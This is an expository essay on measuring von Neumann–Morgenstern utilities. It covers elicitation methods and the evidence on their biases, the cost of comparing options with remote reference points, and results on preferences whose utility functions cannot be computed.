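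The later comparisons are also as finely balanced as the original choice. At the kth comparison, the utilities of x and the mixture differ by at most 2⁻ᵏ of the scale. This is at most eight millionths by the 17th comparison and less than one millionth by the 20th, which is smaller than the gap between the two options. *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory* (2022) argues that deciding between two very similar options is much harder than deciding when one is much better. If so, an agent that calibrates its options to avoid one difficult comparison will face several equally difficult ones.

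Calibration also can't make an agent's judgement more precise. Suppose the agent makes mistakes only when two options differ in utility by less than some amount δ. If it makes a mistake during the bisection, the midpoint must be within δ of the true utility, and it becomes an endpoint of the range the agent keeps. The final range therefore always comes within δ of the true utility, but extra comparisons can't guarantee anything closer. Careless mistakes cause larger errors. If the commuter mistakenly picks the even chance of the train over the bus at the first comparison, then answers correctly afterward, her estimate for the bus approaches 0.5 instead of 0.7.

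An agent that uses bisection usually ends up with a range instead of an exact number. *Three key problems* therefore describes the theorem as producing an algorithm that converges on a utility function, not the function itself. If two options are equally good, their ranges may never separate, and the agent can't tell whether they are equal or just very close. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (2023) deals with such limits by proving a version of the theorem in intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. In this version, preferences reflect what the agent can observe or verify, and being unable to compare two lotteries is different from being indifferent between them. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a proof that a computer can check, including constructive demonstrations that a utility function exists. Checking the proof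 by computer doesn't reduce the number of comparisons an agent has to make.

### Asking people for probabilities or sure amounts

Decision analysts commonly measure utility in one of two ways. In the probability-equivalence method, they fix the sure outcome and ask which probability would make a gamble equally good, as in the calibration above. In the certainty-equivalence method, they fix the gamble and ask which sure amount would be equally good. Both methods give the same utilities for someone who satisfies the axioms. If £40 is as good as an even chance of £100 or nothing, then £40 has a utility of 0.5 by either method.

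Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, found signs that the choice of method matters. They looked at 28 utility functions from five earlier studies. Peter Fishburn and Gary Kochenberger had split each function at a target level of wealth or return. The shape of each part indicates a person's attitude to risk. A person is risk-averse, preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, if each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, and risk-seeking, preferring the gamble, if each extra pound adds more.

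| Method | Utility functions | Risk-seeking below the target | Risk-averse above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for sure amounts | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Asking for probabilities | 11 | 2 | 3 |

The two methods gave nearly opposite results, but the studies also differed in other ways, including the people who took part. In their own experiments, Hershey and colleagues found that people generally seemed more willing to take risks when asked for sure amounts than when asked for probabilities. The earlier studies fit this finding below the target but not above it, so the method probably wasn't the only reason their results differed. Hershey and colleagues also found that answers depended on the probabilities and amounts in the gambles, whether the gambles combined gains with losses, whether people were taking on a risk or passing it to someone else, and how the questions were worded.

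*Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) tested the two methods on the same people by using each person's first answer to construct a second question. Suppose someone values an even chance of £100 at £40. If later asked what chance of £100 is as good as £40, they should answer 50%. Even someone who consistently overestimates or underestimates probabilities should pass this test. Four experiments, which covered gains and losses and asked the questions in both orders, all found serious inconsistencies.

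They suggest that people change their point of reference when asked for a probability. With a sure £40 on offer, the gamble looks like a chance to gain £60 or lose £40. People who dislike losses then demand a higher chance of winning. Random errors could also bias the results, but not in the pattern Hershey and Schoemaker found.

This bias would be hard to correct with a fixed adjustment. A follow-up, *Bias in Utility Assessments*, found that the size and direction of the bias depend on the probability in the gamble and the difference between the outcomes. Showing people a particular number before they answered could also change the direction. Bisection always begins by showing people a particular gamble, so the procedure itself might influence their answers.

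### Comparing gambles with gambles

Both methods ask people to compare a gamble with a certain outcome. Many people value certainty more than the axioms allow, which psychologists call the certainty effect. They may insist on a very high chance of B before giving up a sure x, which leads the analyst to overestimate the utility of x.

McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, proposed comparing lotteries only with other lotteries. An analyst might offer the commuter an even chance of the bus or a walk, and look for the chance of the train that she finds equally good. If she settles on 35%, the utility of the bus is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. The independence axiom implies that the ordinary method must give the same result, because the analyst has mixed both sides of the ordinary comparison with an equal chance of a walk. But if the commuter gives too much weight to certainty, she might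 insist on an 80% chance of the train before giving up a sure bus, and the ordinary method would give 0.8.

This method takes no more comparisons than before, because the analyst only has to search between 0 and 50%. However, the two options in each comparison differ by half as much in utility, because both are mixed with a walk. McCord and de Neufville also avoid using one answer to construct the next question, a practice that can pass on errors and even magnify them. They report that experiments support their procedure.

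Later evidence also suggests that certainty is a large part of the problem. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found that expected utility theory predicted participants' choices well when all options were clearly uncertain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of participants.

### The trade-off method

An analyst who compares one lottery with another still has to know the probabilities, and the client has to understand them. In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) avoid both requirements by adapting a technique for measuring utility one feature at a time. They ask people how much better one possible result would have to be to make up for a fixed loss in another.

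In their first experiment, people imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation without knowing which disease they had. The common operation would give them 5 more years of life if they had disease 1 and 6 if they had disease 2. The new operation would give them only 2 years with disease 1, but Y years with disease 2. Each person wrote down the Y that would make the operations equally good. The average answer was 11.3 years. The researchers then replaced the 6 years with the person's own answer and asked again, and did the same twice more with each new answer. The averages were 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years.

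If q is the probability of disease 2 and x₁ is the first answer, then

q × (u(x₁) − u(6)) = (1 − q) × (u(5) − u(2))

The right-hand side stays the same for the second question, so moving from x₁ to x₂ adds as much utility as moving from 6 years to x₁. The value of q doesn't matter, as long as it is above zero and the person uses the same value each time. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and the fourth answer has a utility of 1, the first three answers have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

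Wakker and Deneffe gave these questions to 54 students and medical residents. They excluded nine people whose answers were missing or inconsistent and four for whom no lifespan was long enough to balance the last choice, leaving 41. They then measured the same people's utilities by asking for sure amounts and, for 20 of them, by asking for probabilities. A second experiment, with 14 finance researchers and 28 economics students, used investments whose returns depended on an election. Wakker and Deneffe kept 36 sets of answers. For the outcomes that had utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 under the trade-off method, the probability questions gave much higher utilities on average.

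| Method | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities, years of life | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Probabilities, money | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Asking for sure amounts gave results closer to the trade-off method. For years of life, the amounts were 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4, when they should have matched 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1. These differences were statistically significant, but those for money were not.

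The gap between 0.25 and 0.54 is wider than the range left after two bisection steps. Eighteen more steps would have narrowed one method's estimate of these people's utility to within a millionth, but another method's estimate would still have differed from it by more than a quarter of the scale.

Wakker and Deneffe conclude that utility rises in a similar way with years of life and with money. On their account, people appeared more cautious about years of life because their answers departed further from expected utility theory, not because their utilities were different. However, the choices were hypothetical, and everyone answered the trade-off questions first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the later answers. The study also had no independent measure of people's true utilities, so the disagreement between the methods shows that at least one of them is wrong but doesn't show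 that the trade-off method is right.

The main argument for the trade-off method is therefore theoretical. It gives the correct utilities even if people replace probabilities with distorted weights, as in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, provided that the reference outcomes (the 5 and 2 years) lie outside the range being measured. Andreoni and Sprenger's results count strongly against prospect theory's account of probabilities and support the idea that people have a direct preference for certainty. The trade-off method can still work if people have that preference, because none of the options it uses is certain.

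But this method takes more work. The questions are harder to understand at first, and some people may take shortcuts. In the two experiments, 16 people made every step the same size, which may have reflected their real preferences or just been an easy way to answer. Errors also accumulate because each question depends on the previous answer. Wakker and Deneffe estimate that, if the errors were independent, the ninth answer would have about three times the error of the first.

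The method can also take far more comparisons than bisection. An agent that moves up in equal steps may need as many as a thousand steps to place one outcome to within a thousandth of the scale, and each step requires a separate search to find the right size. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can get the same precision by bisection, using ten comparisons with mixtures of B and W.

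## Why distant reference points make utilities expensive

Counting comparisons treats them all as equally hard. The commuter compared the bus with the train and with walking. All three were ways of making the same journey, so each comparison was much like the choices she faced. But a global utility function scores complete outcomes on one scale for all decisions, using a single pair of reference lotteries. Those references may have little in common with the options in a particular decision, so comparing an option with them may take far more work than comparing the options with each other.

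### The sandwich argument

Suppose the commuter is deciding whether to buy a sandwich at the station. She thinks about the price, how hungry she is and whether she could get something cheaper later. She doesn't think about her third cousins, a local election in Siberia or life on other planets, because buying a sandwich won't change any of them.

To give each option a utility, she has to compare it with mixtures of the two references, B and W. On a global scale these are complete descriptions of how the world might turn out, and they can differ from her options in every respect:

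| | Buy | Don't buy | B | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | Sandwich | None | Soup | None |
| Money left | £16 | £20 | £35 | £5 |
| Third cousins | 40 | 40 | 55 | 12 |
| Winner in Siberia | Candidate P | Candidate P | Candidate Q | Candidate R |
| Life on other planets | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No |

Her two options differ only in the first two rows. But to compare buying the sandwich with an even chance of B or W, she has to decide how much she cares about all five. She must do the same for not buying it, and measure both options precisely enough to see which is better. If they differ by one millionth of the gap between B and W, she needs about 20 comparisons for each. Suppose she can choose directly between the options in five seconds but needs an hour for each comparison with the references. Measuring both options then takes 40 hours. Some of her thinking would carry over from one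 comparison to the next, but even the first takes 720 times as long as choosing directly.

Comparing options directly saves less work when a decision has wider consequences. Leaving a job affects where a person lives, whom she sees and what she can afford, so even a direct comparison involves many considerations. A political leader deciding whether to invade another country has even more to consider. Such decisions are hard by any method, although an agent can often split them into parts with more limited effects.

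The argument also applies to anyone trying to predict what the commuter will do. If they know that she is hungry and that the sandwich is cheap, they can make a good guess without working out how she values life on other planets.

### References that go out of date

The commuter could choose reference points closer to everyday life, such as an ordinary day with an excellent lunch and an ordinary day with no lunch. These share almost everything with her options, so she can compare them easily at first.

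But suppose she chose the references before the Siberian election, when she thought two candidates were equally likely to win. After she hears the result, both of her options include a known winner, while both references still give each candidate an even chance. To compare the sandwich with the references, she again has to decide how much she cares about the election. Everything she learns can add another difference like this.

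She could avoid this by updating the references every day. Today's references would be today with an excellent lunch and today with no lunch. But Monday's and Tuesday's utilities would then be on different scales, so if Monday's lunch scored 0.6 and Tuesday's scored 0.5, she couldn't conclude that Monday's was better. To convert one scale into the other, she would have to measure Tuesday's references against Monday's, taking into account everything she had learned in between.

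### When a utility difference changes

The size of a utility difference seems useful for judging how firm a preference is. A large difference might mean that the agent is unlikely to change its mind after more thought, or if the options change slightly. But the number depends on two gaps:

difference in utility = gap between the options ÷ gap between the references

Suppose the commuter measures both gaps by how much she enjoys a cup of tea. Buying the sandwich is better than not buying it by two cups, and B is better than W by 100 cups, so the difference in utility is 0.02. She thinks for longer, and it falls to 0.01. At least three different changes could explain this:

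| | Gap between options | Gap between references | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |
| She likes the sandwich less | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| She cares more about B and W | 2 | 200 | 0.01 |
| Both gaps grow | 3 | 300 | 0.01 |

Her preference for the sandwich has weakened in the first case, stayed the same in the second and grown stronger in the third. Someone who saw only the two utilities could not tell which had happened.

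Measuring other options can help. The ratio of two utility differences doesn't depend on the references, B and W. If the gap between B and W doubles, every other difference on the scale halves. So if the difference between coffee and no coffee stays at 0.01 while the sandwich's halves, she has probably changed her mind about the sandwich. But she has to measure the coffee again to find out, and if she has measured only food and drink, a general loss of appetite looks the same as a wider gap between B and W.

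It is simpler to measure the firmness of her preference directly, by asking how much the options would have to change before she reversed her choice. If the sandwich costs £4 and she would pay up to £5.50, the price would have to rise by £1.50. She might still revise this figure if she reconsidered the value of money, but reconsidering Siberia would not affect it.

### Rough estimates and local units

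An obvious objection is that nobody would calculate the utility of a sandwich this way. The commuter could count the taste as +5 and the price as −3, get +2, and buy it. Anyone who lacks the computing power for an exact calculation should approximate, and this rough sum could approximate the global one. It will usually lead to the same choice.

However, the sum estimates only the difference between her two options, not where either lies between B and W, and she could do it without choosing any reference points. It works because the things she leaves out are the same whether or not she buys the sandwich. The objection therefore shows that an agent can choose as its global utility function would require. This is compatible with the sandwich argument, which is only against making those choices by scoring each option on the global scale.

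*Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* describes the appeal of another approach, scoring options separately: even a very uncertain estimate seems worth using if one keeps track of the error bars. But to compare options this way, an agent must know which errors they share. Suppose the commuter estimates a utility of 0.430001 with the sandwich and 0.430000 without it, and either could be wrong by 0.1. If she treats the errors as independent, the estimates are almost useless for choosing between the options. If all the uncertainty comes from things the options share, such as her third cousins and the election, both estimates are wrong by the same amount and the sandwich is certainly better. Once she has subtracted the shared errors, she is comparing the options directly.

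She could also use different reference points for different decisions. For example, she could use an excellent lunch and no lunch when choosing food, and two familiar jobs when choosing work. This would give her several local utility functions instead of a single global one.

Local functions may be enough for many purposes. Wentworth (2018), in *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't really depend on ranking every possible state of the universe, a requirement that keeps the mathematics simple. He adds that the main idea also applies to a small neighbourhood of states, where an agent whose choices don't fit a utility function can waste resources through those choices alone. If this is right, the commuter has a reason to choose consistently between lunches but doesn't need to put lunches and Siberian elections on the same scale.

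She can sometimes connect the local scales without comparing anything remote. If her scale for lunches and her scale for days out share two outcomes, she can use those to convert one scale into the other, then connect days out to holidays in the same way. But errors build up along the chain. If each conversion overstates the next unit by 1%, the final unit is about twice as large as it should be after 70 conversions.

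Another way to handle changing reference points is to choose a stable unit. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. If the commuter changes her mind about how many QALYs a sandwich is worth, she is more likely to have reconsidered the sandwich than the value of health.

But the value of an extra year can depend on how long a person lives. It is hard to compare the difference between living 50 and 51 years with the difference between living 1,000 and 1,001, and more thought might change the answer. The value of a year varies even over ordinary lifespans. By the trade-off method, going from 6 years of life to 11.3 added as much utility for Wakker and Deneffe's participants, on average, as going from 23.1 to 31.5, so a year in the first range was worth about 1.6 times as much as a year in the second.

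The commuter can reduce this problem by specifying the unit more exactly, for example as the 51st year of a healthy life. To be useful, the unit only has to be more stable than the difference between two options she has just encountered. A stable unit helps show what she has changed her mind about. But she would still need many comparisons to measure the value of a sandwich, because it is worth such a tiny fraction of a healthy year.

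### Camara's lemma

A result in economics seems to contradict the sandwich argument. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, treats the agent as an algorithm that reads a description of the available lotteries and picks one. Each outcome is a list of features x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with values between 0 and 1, and every feature after xₙ is zero. By Lemma 4, if the agent maximises expected utility and chooses in polynomial time, then its utility function can be approximated quickly.

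Because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, Camara fixes them separately for each number of features:

uₙ(x) = (u(x) − u(0, …, 0)) ÷ (u(1, …, 1) − u(0, …, 0))

The lemma guarantees an algorithm that takes any outcome x and any margin of error ε, and returns a number within ε of uₙ(x). Its running time is polynomial in n and 1/ε.

The proof uses the agent's own choices to measure its utilities, much as in calibration. It is simplest for an agent that always prefers more of every feature, so that (1, …, 1) is the best outcome and (0, …, 0) is the worst:

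1. List the probabilities ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, up to at most 1.
2. For each probability y on the list, construct a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability y and the worst outcome otherwise. Its utility is y.
3. Run the agent's choice algorithm on a menu that contains only x and this lottery.
4. Return the largest y for which the agent chooses x, or 0 if there is none.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and x has a utility of 0.73. The agent chooses x over the lotteries with utilities of 0.1 to 0.7 and rejects it for those with utilities of 0.8 and above. The method returns 0.7, which is within 0.1 of the correct value. In general, if the method returns y, the agent chooses x over the lottery with utility y but not over the one with utility y + ε, so the utility of x lies between y and y + ε.

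This takes at most 1/ε choices. If the number of digits is fixed, the description of each menu grows in proportion to n, so the total time is polynomial. Suppose there are 100 features, each menu description has 3,000 characters, and the agent needs 3,000² = 9 million steps to choose. With ε = 0.001, the method makes 1,000 choices and takes 9 billion steps, or nine seconds at a billion steps a second. Bisection would need ten choices and take about a tenth of a second.

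The printed proof needs two small repairs. First, it gives the *worst* outcome probability y, which would make the largest y equal to 1 for every x when ε = 0.1, so the best and worst outcomes must be swapped. Second, it uses the best and worst outcomes as references, but the definition of uₙ uses the all-ones and all-zeros outcomes. If the two pairs differ, one can also measure the all-ones and all-zeros outcomes and rescale, though this magnifies the errors if all ones and all zeros are almost equally good.

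Conversely, an algorithm that calculates utilities quickly can choose between two or three lotteries by working out their expected utilities and picking the best, as Camara points out for menus of three. Because the calculation is approximate, it may take much longer to separate lotteries that are almost equally good. Camara's main theorems show that choosing from large menus can be intractable even when utilities are easy to calculate.

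### Easy choices with hard utilities

According to the lemma, if an agent can quickly choose between any two lotteries, it can also quickly measure its utilities. The commuter can quickly choose whether to buy a sandwich, yet she seems unable to measure the utility of buying it. The lemma doesn't rule this out, for two reasons.

Camara changes the scale with n, the number of features a choice involves. If the sandwich involves three features, the local references are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, …), which agree with the options on everything else. With a fixed pair of references that differ in a million features, the calculation may still take polynomial time, but n is now a million instead of three. Suppose the commuter needs n² steps to compare outcomes that differ in n features. She then needs nine steps for a comparison with the local references and a trillion for one with the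 fixed references. At a billion steps a second, each of her 40 comparisons with the fixed references would take about 17 minutes. An agent can therefore satisfy the lemma and still find global utilities too slow to compute for everyday use.

The other reason is that the lemma assumes the agent can make every two-option choice quickly, including choices it will never face. If it can make only the everyday choices quickly, its utilities can still be intractable to compute. For example, an agent's outcomes might each consist of a lunch and a number puzzle, which is a list of whole numbers and a target. The agent's utility is 1 if some of the numbers add up exactly to the target and 0 if they don't, plus 0.1 if lunch is a sandwich. The options it actually faces always contain the same puzzle, so it can choose the sandwich immediately without looking at the numbers.

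Now suppose that neither reference includes a sandwich. In B, the list contains only the number 1 and the target is 1, so the utility is 1. In W, the list contains only the number 2 and the target is 1, so the utility is 0. To measure the sandwich's utility, the agent compares the sandwich option with an even chance of B or W, which has a utility of 0.5. The sandwich option has a utility of 1.1 if the agent's puzzle has a solution and 0.1 if it doesn't, so this single comparison reveals whether a solution exists. Since the number puzzle is NP-hard, so is measuring the utility of the sandwich, even very roughly.

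This agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms. The example is consistent with the lemma because some of the agent's two-option choices are intractable, though those choices never come up. The agent could make measurement easy again by choosing new reference points with the same puzzle as its current options, but it would have to replace them whenever the puzzle changed.

Few people care about number puzzles, but comparisons with remote worlds can require difficult calculations for other reasons. Camara gives the example of an investor offered shares in a company whose profits are high only if a delivery network has a short enough route. The investor may know exactly what the shares are worth in either case and still be unable to choose without solving the routing problem. Camara excludes such cases by assuming that descriptions explicitly list the value of each feature. Descriptions of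 remote reference points rarely do this, so the agent may have to work out what those worlds would be like before it can decide how good they are.

### When comparisons with the references cost more

The sandwich argument must therefore assume that comparisons with the references take more effort than the comparisons the agent actually faces. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't imply this. Without this assumption, the only extra effort comes from the number of comparisons.

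The premise is plausible when the available options are similar to each other but not to the references. Shubatt and Yang (2024) base a theory of choice on this idea. In their model, two options are easier to compare if they are more similar feature by feature, or if one is closer to being better in every respect. The second condition makes it easy to recognise a world that is better in every way. It doesn't help in the same way when bisection begins, because the option is then compared with an even chance of B or W, which is a gamble between something much better and something much worse.

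Sometimes the agent may have no answer. In *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, the author asks how anyone could compare a world where the only food is peach ice cream with one where Shakespeare never existed. The author can't do so reliably, and doesn't regard this as indifference. A commenter on Wentworth's post says that a bounded agent may form a preference between unfamiliar options only when it has to choose, using whatever information and rules of thumb come to mind. If so, measuring the same sandwich's utility twice might give different results.

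Remote references can also make answers less precise. DRMacIver (2022) argues that real agents choose partly at random when two options are nearly equal, largely because they can't judge the options exactly. An agent might pick the better one only 60% of the time. Calibration deliberately produces these near-ties, and comparing an option with a distant reference adds uncertainty about every way the two differ. Suppose the commuter's judgements against B and W vary randomly by about 0.01, while the sandwich makes a difference of one millionth. If the errors are independent, she would need on the order of (0.01 ÷ 0.000001)² = 100 million comparisons to detect the difference.

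Distant reference points do not always make comparisons harder. When people bet small sums, the outcomes may differ only in money, and £0 and £100 are as easy to compare with £40 as any other amounts. Reference points can also make a choice easier. Someone choosing between a boat and a year of music lessons may find it hard to compare them directly, but know roughly what each is worth to her in money because she has often bought similar things.

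An agent may also be willing to make difficult comparisons if it can use the results many times. Calibrating 100 outcomes to within a thousandth takes 1,000 comparisons. If each takes as much effort as 50 direct comparisons, the whole scale takes as much effort as 50,000. That could be worthwhile for a hospital that chooses between the same treatments thousands of times a year, but not for a commuter choosing a sandwich.

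## Preference orderings whose utility function cannot be computed

All the methods so far assume that each comparison eventually gives an answer, which lets an agent measure a utility as precisely as it likes. For some preferences, this assumption fails. A utility function exists, but no algorithm can calculate its values, however long it runs.

### Computable numbers, functions and preferences

A real number is computable if some program can approximate it to any precision. Given k, the program returns a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of the number. √2 and π are computable, but most real numbers aren't, because there are only countably many programs. A function f is computable if one algorithm can turn any program for x into a program for f(x).

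Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, define computable preferences in a similar way. Their options are bundles of goods in which the amount of each good is a non-negative computable number. A strict preference ≻ is computable if there is an algorithm that takes programs for computing bundles x and y and returns 1 exactly when x ≻ y. If x isn't better than y, the algorithm may return something else or run forever.

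### Why computable functions are continuous

Suppose the commuter's utility is 1 if she reaches work by nine o'clock and 0 if she is late. For an arrival at exactly nine, an algorithm for this function has to return a number close to 1. The algorithm must stop after reading finitely many approximations of the arrival time, the last of which might place the arrival within a millisecond of nine. An arrival half a millisecond late fits the same approximations, so the algorithm would return the same number for it, although the correct utility is 0.

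This argument applies to any function that jumps, so computable functions must be continuous. Richter and Wong's algorithms receive the program for x and could use its code as well as its output. Yiannis Moschovakis proved in 1964 that functions computable in this sense are also continuous, so access to the code doesn't make a function that jumps computable.

The same preferences can have one utility function that is computable and another that isn't. If an agent wants more of some quantity x, u(x) = x represents its preferences and is computable. The function built by giving the fractions weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on also represents them, but its value jumps at every fraction. For example, it jumps by 1/2 as x rises past the first fraction on the list. No algorithm can compute this function, because the algorithm would have to distinguish a number equal to that fraction from one just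 above it.

### Why indifference may never be established

An agent with programs that compute two numbers may want to know whether the numbers are equal. If they differ, it can find out by calculating both precisely enough. If they are equal, each new approximation leaves open the possibility that they differ by some smaller amount.

No cleverer algorithm can avoid this problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. For any program P, let y be 2⁻ᵗ if P stops at step t, and 0 if P never stops. The number y is computable, because we can find it to within 2⁻ᵏ by running P for k steps and returning 2⁻ᵗ if P has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. But y equals 0 exactly when P never stops, so an algorithm that could confirm every true equality would confirm that P never stops whenever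 it doesn't. Running P would confirm that it stops whenever it does, so running P alongside that algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Suppose an agent that prefers more gold to less must choose between y grams of gold and none. If P never stops, the agent is indifferent, but it may never be able to work this out. As Richter and Wong point out, indifference is generally uncomputable even when strict preference is computable.

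An agent that refuses to choose between two options until it has found the better one or confirmed a tie could wait forever. If its utility function is computable, it can avoid this by calculating the difference between the two utilities to within some small ε and taking the option that looks better. It then loses at most ε.

### Richter and Wong's theorem

Richter and Wong prove that a strict preference over non-negative bundles is computable if and only if some computable utility function represents it. They assume that the preference is asymmetric (x ≻ y rules out y ≻ x) and negatively transitive (if x ≻ y, any third bundle is worse than x or better than y). These conditions are equivalent to completeness and transitivity of ≿, where x ≿ y means that y isn't better than x. They don't have to assume continuity, because computable preferences of this kind are always continuous.

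One direction is easy. If u is computable and u(x) > u(y), an algorithm can confirm this by calculating both values until their ranges separate. The other direction is harder, because Debreu's construction relies on recognising when two options are equally good. Richter and Wong use only strict preferences:

1. List bundles v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, with fractions for their quantities, so that whenever x ≻ y, some bundle on the list lies strictly between them. No two bundles on the list are equally good, and none is the best or worst possible.
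2. Match these bundles with the fractions between 0 and 1, in the same order.
3. To measure x, compare it with all the bundles on the list by running a few steps of each comparison in turn.
4. Whenever a bundle turns out to be better than x, its fraction is an upper limit for u(x). Whenever one turns out to be worse, its fraction is a lower limit. Stop when the limits are close enough.

Comparing x with a bundle exactly as good may never end, but the list contains at most one such bundle. Comparisons with the others bring the limits as close together as the agent likes. By working on the comparisons in turn, a little at a time, the agent keeps the endless one from holding up the rest.

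The first step works because the space of bundles has no gaps. Suppose x ≻ y and no bundle were ranked strictly between them. Every bundle on the straight line from x to y would then be better than y or worse than x, but not both. An algorithm could repeatedly halve the line to close in on a single computable bundle with bundles of both kinds arbitrarily close to it, which would contradict continuity.

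If the agent doesn't strictly prefer any bundle to another, the utility function can be a constant. The theorem covers any other computable preference over these bundles, but it doesn't limit how long the calculation takes. A bundle just above x may come very late in the list, or comparing it with x may take trillions of steps.

### Continuous preferences with no computable utility function

Bridges and Richman argued earlier, in *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem on the existence of a utility function* (1991), that an algorithmic version of Debreu's theorem can fail. Richter and Wong cite this counterexample in *Computable preference and utility* (1999). It is compatible with their own theorem only if the two results rest on different assumptions. In *Computable Demand*, they say that several other approaches to computability have also led to negative results.

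A simple example, separate from Bridges and Richman's, shows one way for a computable version to fail. A tea drinker wants the amount of sugar in her cup to be as close as possible to c spoonfuls. To define c, number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let

c = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which program n eventually stops

Her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, so Debreu's theorem guarantees a continuous utility function. One such function is u(x) = −|x − c|, which is highest at c and falls steadily on either side.

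Suppose some utility function for her preferences were computable. To find out whether c is above or below 0.5, an algorithm could calculate the utilities of 0.4 and 0.6 spoonfuls. If 0.6 is better, c is above 0.5. By repeating this with new midpoints, the algorithm could calculate c to any precision. (No midpoint can equal c, because c is not a fraction.)

The algorithm could then solve the halting problem. To find out whether program 20 stops, it could run all the programs side by side and add 2⁻ⁿ to a running total whenever program n stops. Once the gap between the total and c was less than 2⁻²⁰, program 20 would never stop if it hadn't already, because stopping later would push the total above c. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, these preferences have no computable utility function.

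The tea drinker can still confirm some of her preferences. As more programs stop, the running total rises towards c. If c is above 0.5, the total will eventually pass 0.5, and she can then confirm that she prefers 0.6 spoonfuls to 0.4. But if c is below the midpoint between two amounts, she may never be able to confirm that she prefers the smaller one. Her preferences therefore don't satisfy Richter and Wong's definition, because she can't confirm every strict preference. When strict preferences are computable, their theorem guarantees that a utility function can be computed too.

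### Computable utility without a computable best option

A computable utility function may still have no computable best option. Richter and Wong cite examples by Georg Kreisel from 1958. One construction of such a function covers every computable number between 0 and 2 with short intervals. All programs run side by side, and when program n approximates a number precisely enough, an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ goes around that number. The intervals' total length is at most 1, so they can't cover everything from 0 to 2, and the numbers left over are all uncomputable.

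Every option starts with a utility of 0. For the kth interval found, each option inside it loses 2⁻ᵏ times its distance to the interval's nearer end. Every computable number then has a negative utility, and only numbers outside all the intervals keep a utility of 0. An agent restricted to computable quantities can get a utility as close to 0 as it likes, but whichever option it picks, another computable option is better.

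Richter and Wong show that if a consumer's utility function is quasiconcave, every budget with computable positive prices and income has a computable best bundle. Quasiconcave means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. If each budget has only one best bundle, a single algorithm can find it from the prices and income.

### Computing utilities over lotteries

Bisection against two reference lotteries also has to avoid relying on indifference, because it can get stuck. If the bus is exactly as good as an even chance of the train or a walk, the first comparison may never end. Computing a real number only requires approximating it to any desired precision, so MacIver's (2021) objection that bisection gives only approximations doesn't make a utility uncomputable.

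The commuter can avoid this by using two mixtures in each round, with probabilities one third and two thirds of the way along the remaining range, and alternating between the two comparisons. The bus can't be exactly as good as both mixtures, so she will eventually confirm either that it is better than the lower one or that it is worse than the upper one. Either result removes a third of the range. She needs 18 rounds to find a utility to within a thousandth, instead of the ten comparisons of ordinary bisection. Mixtures closer to the midpoint would take fewer rounds, but she would have to distinguish finer differences.

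Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, proves a general result of this kind, giving conditions under which an agent has a computable utility function whose expected value it maximises. The result applies to outcome spaces such as the real numbers, where a countable set of simple points comes arbitrarily close to every other point and an algorithm can calculate the distances between the simple points. The agent must have preferences over all probability distributions on the outcomes, and these preferences must be continuous and satisfy versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For any simple lottery (one with finitely many simple outcomes and fractional probabilities), an algorithm must also be able to list regions that together cover every distribution better than that lottery, and do the same for every worse one.

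The continuity assumption is stronger than the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. For example, an agent that values every extra pound equally prefers a one-in-a-million chance of £2 million to a sure £1, because the gamble's expected value is £2. Under Lopez-Wild's measure of distance between probability distributions, that gamble is very close to a certainty of nothing. Gambles with smaller chances of proportionally larger prizes can be made as close to it as one likes, and the agent will still prefer them to the pound. Its preferences therefore violate the assumption, even though its utility function, u(x) = x, is easy to compute.

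Lopez-Wild proves the converse, that a computable utility function gives preferences of the required kind, but only for computably compact outcome sets, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether compactness can be dropped, but the example of the agent that values every pound equally shows that some restriction is necessary.

### Preferences known only in stages

The classical theorem assumes that any two lotteries are either equally good or one is better, whether or not the agent can find out which. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* replaces this assumption with stages of knowledge. The agent may know that a quantity lies in some range, and further measurement or calculation can narrow the range. A statement counts as true over a range only if knowing that the quantity lies in that range is enough to confirm the statement.

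Suppose the quantity is x and the agent wants to know when x equals 1. If all it ever learns is that x lies strictly between two numbers, it can confirm that x is greater than 1 or less than 1, but never that they are equal. Lotteries behave in the same way. Over a given range, an agent might

- prefer one lottery to the other
- be indifferent, which means that no narrower range would reveal a preference
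- be unable to compare them, because one part of the range might favour the first lottery and another part the second.

In this theory, it is never an established fact that two lotteries are incomparable, because further information may reveal a preference. Once established, a preference must survive all further information, so the commuter can't yet claim to prefer the train if she might still hear of a delay that would change her mind.

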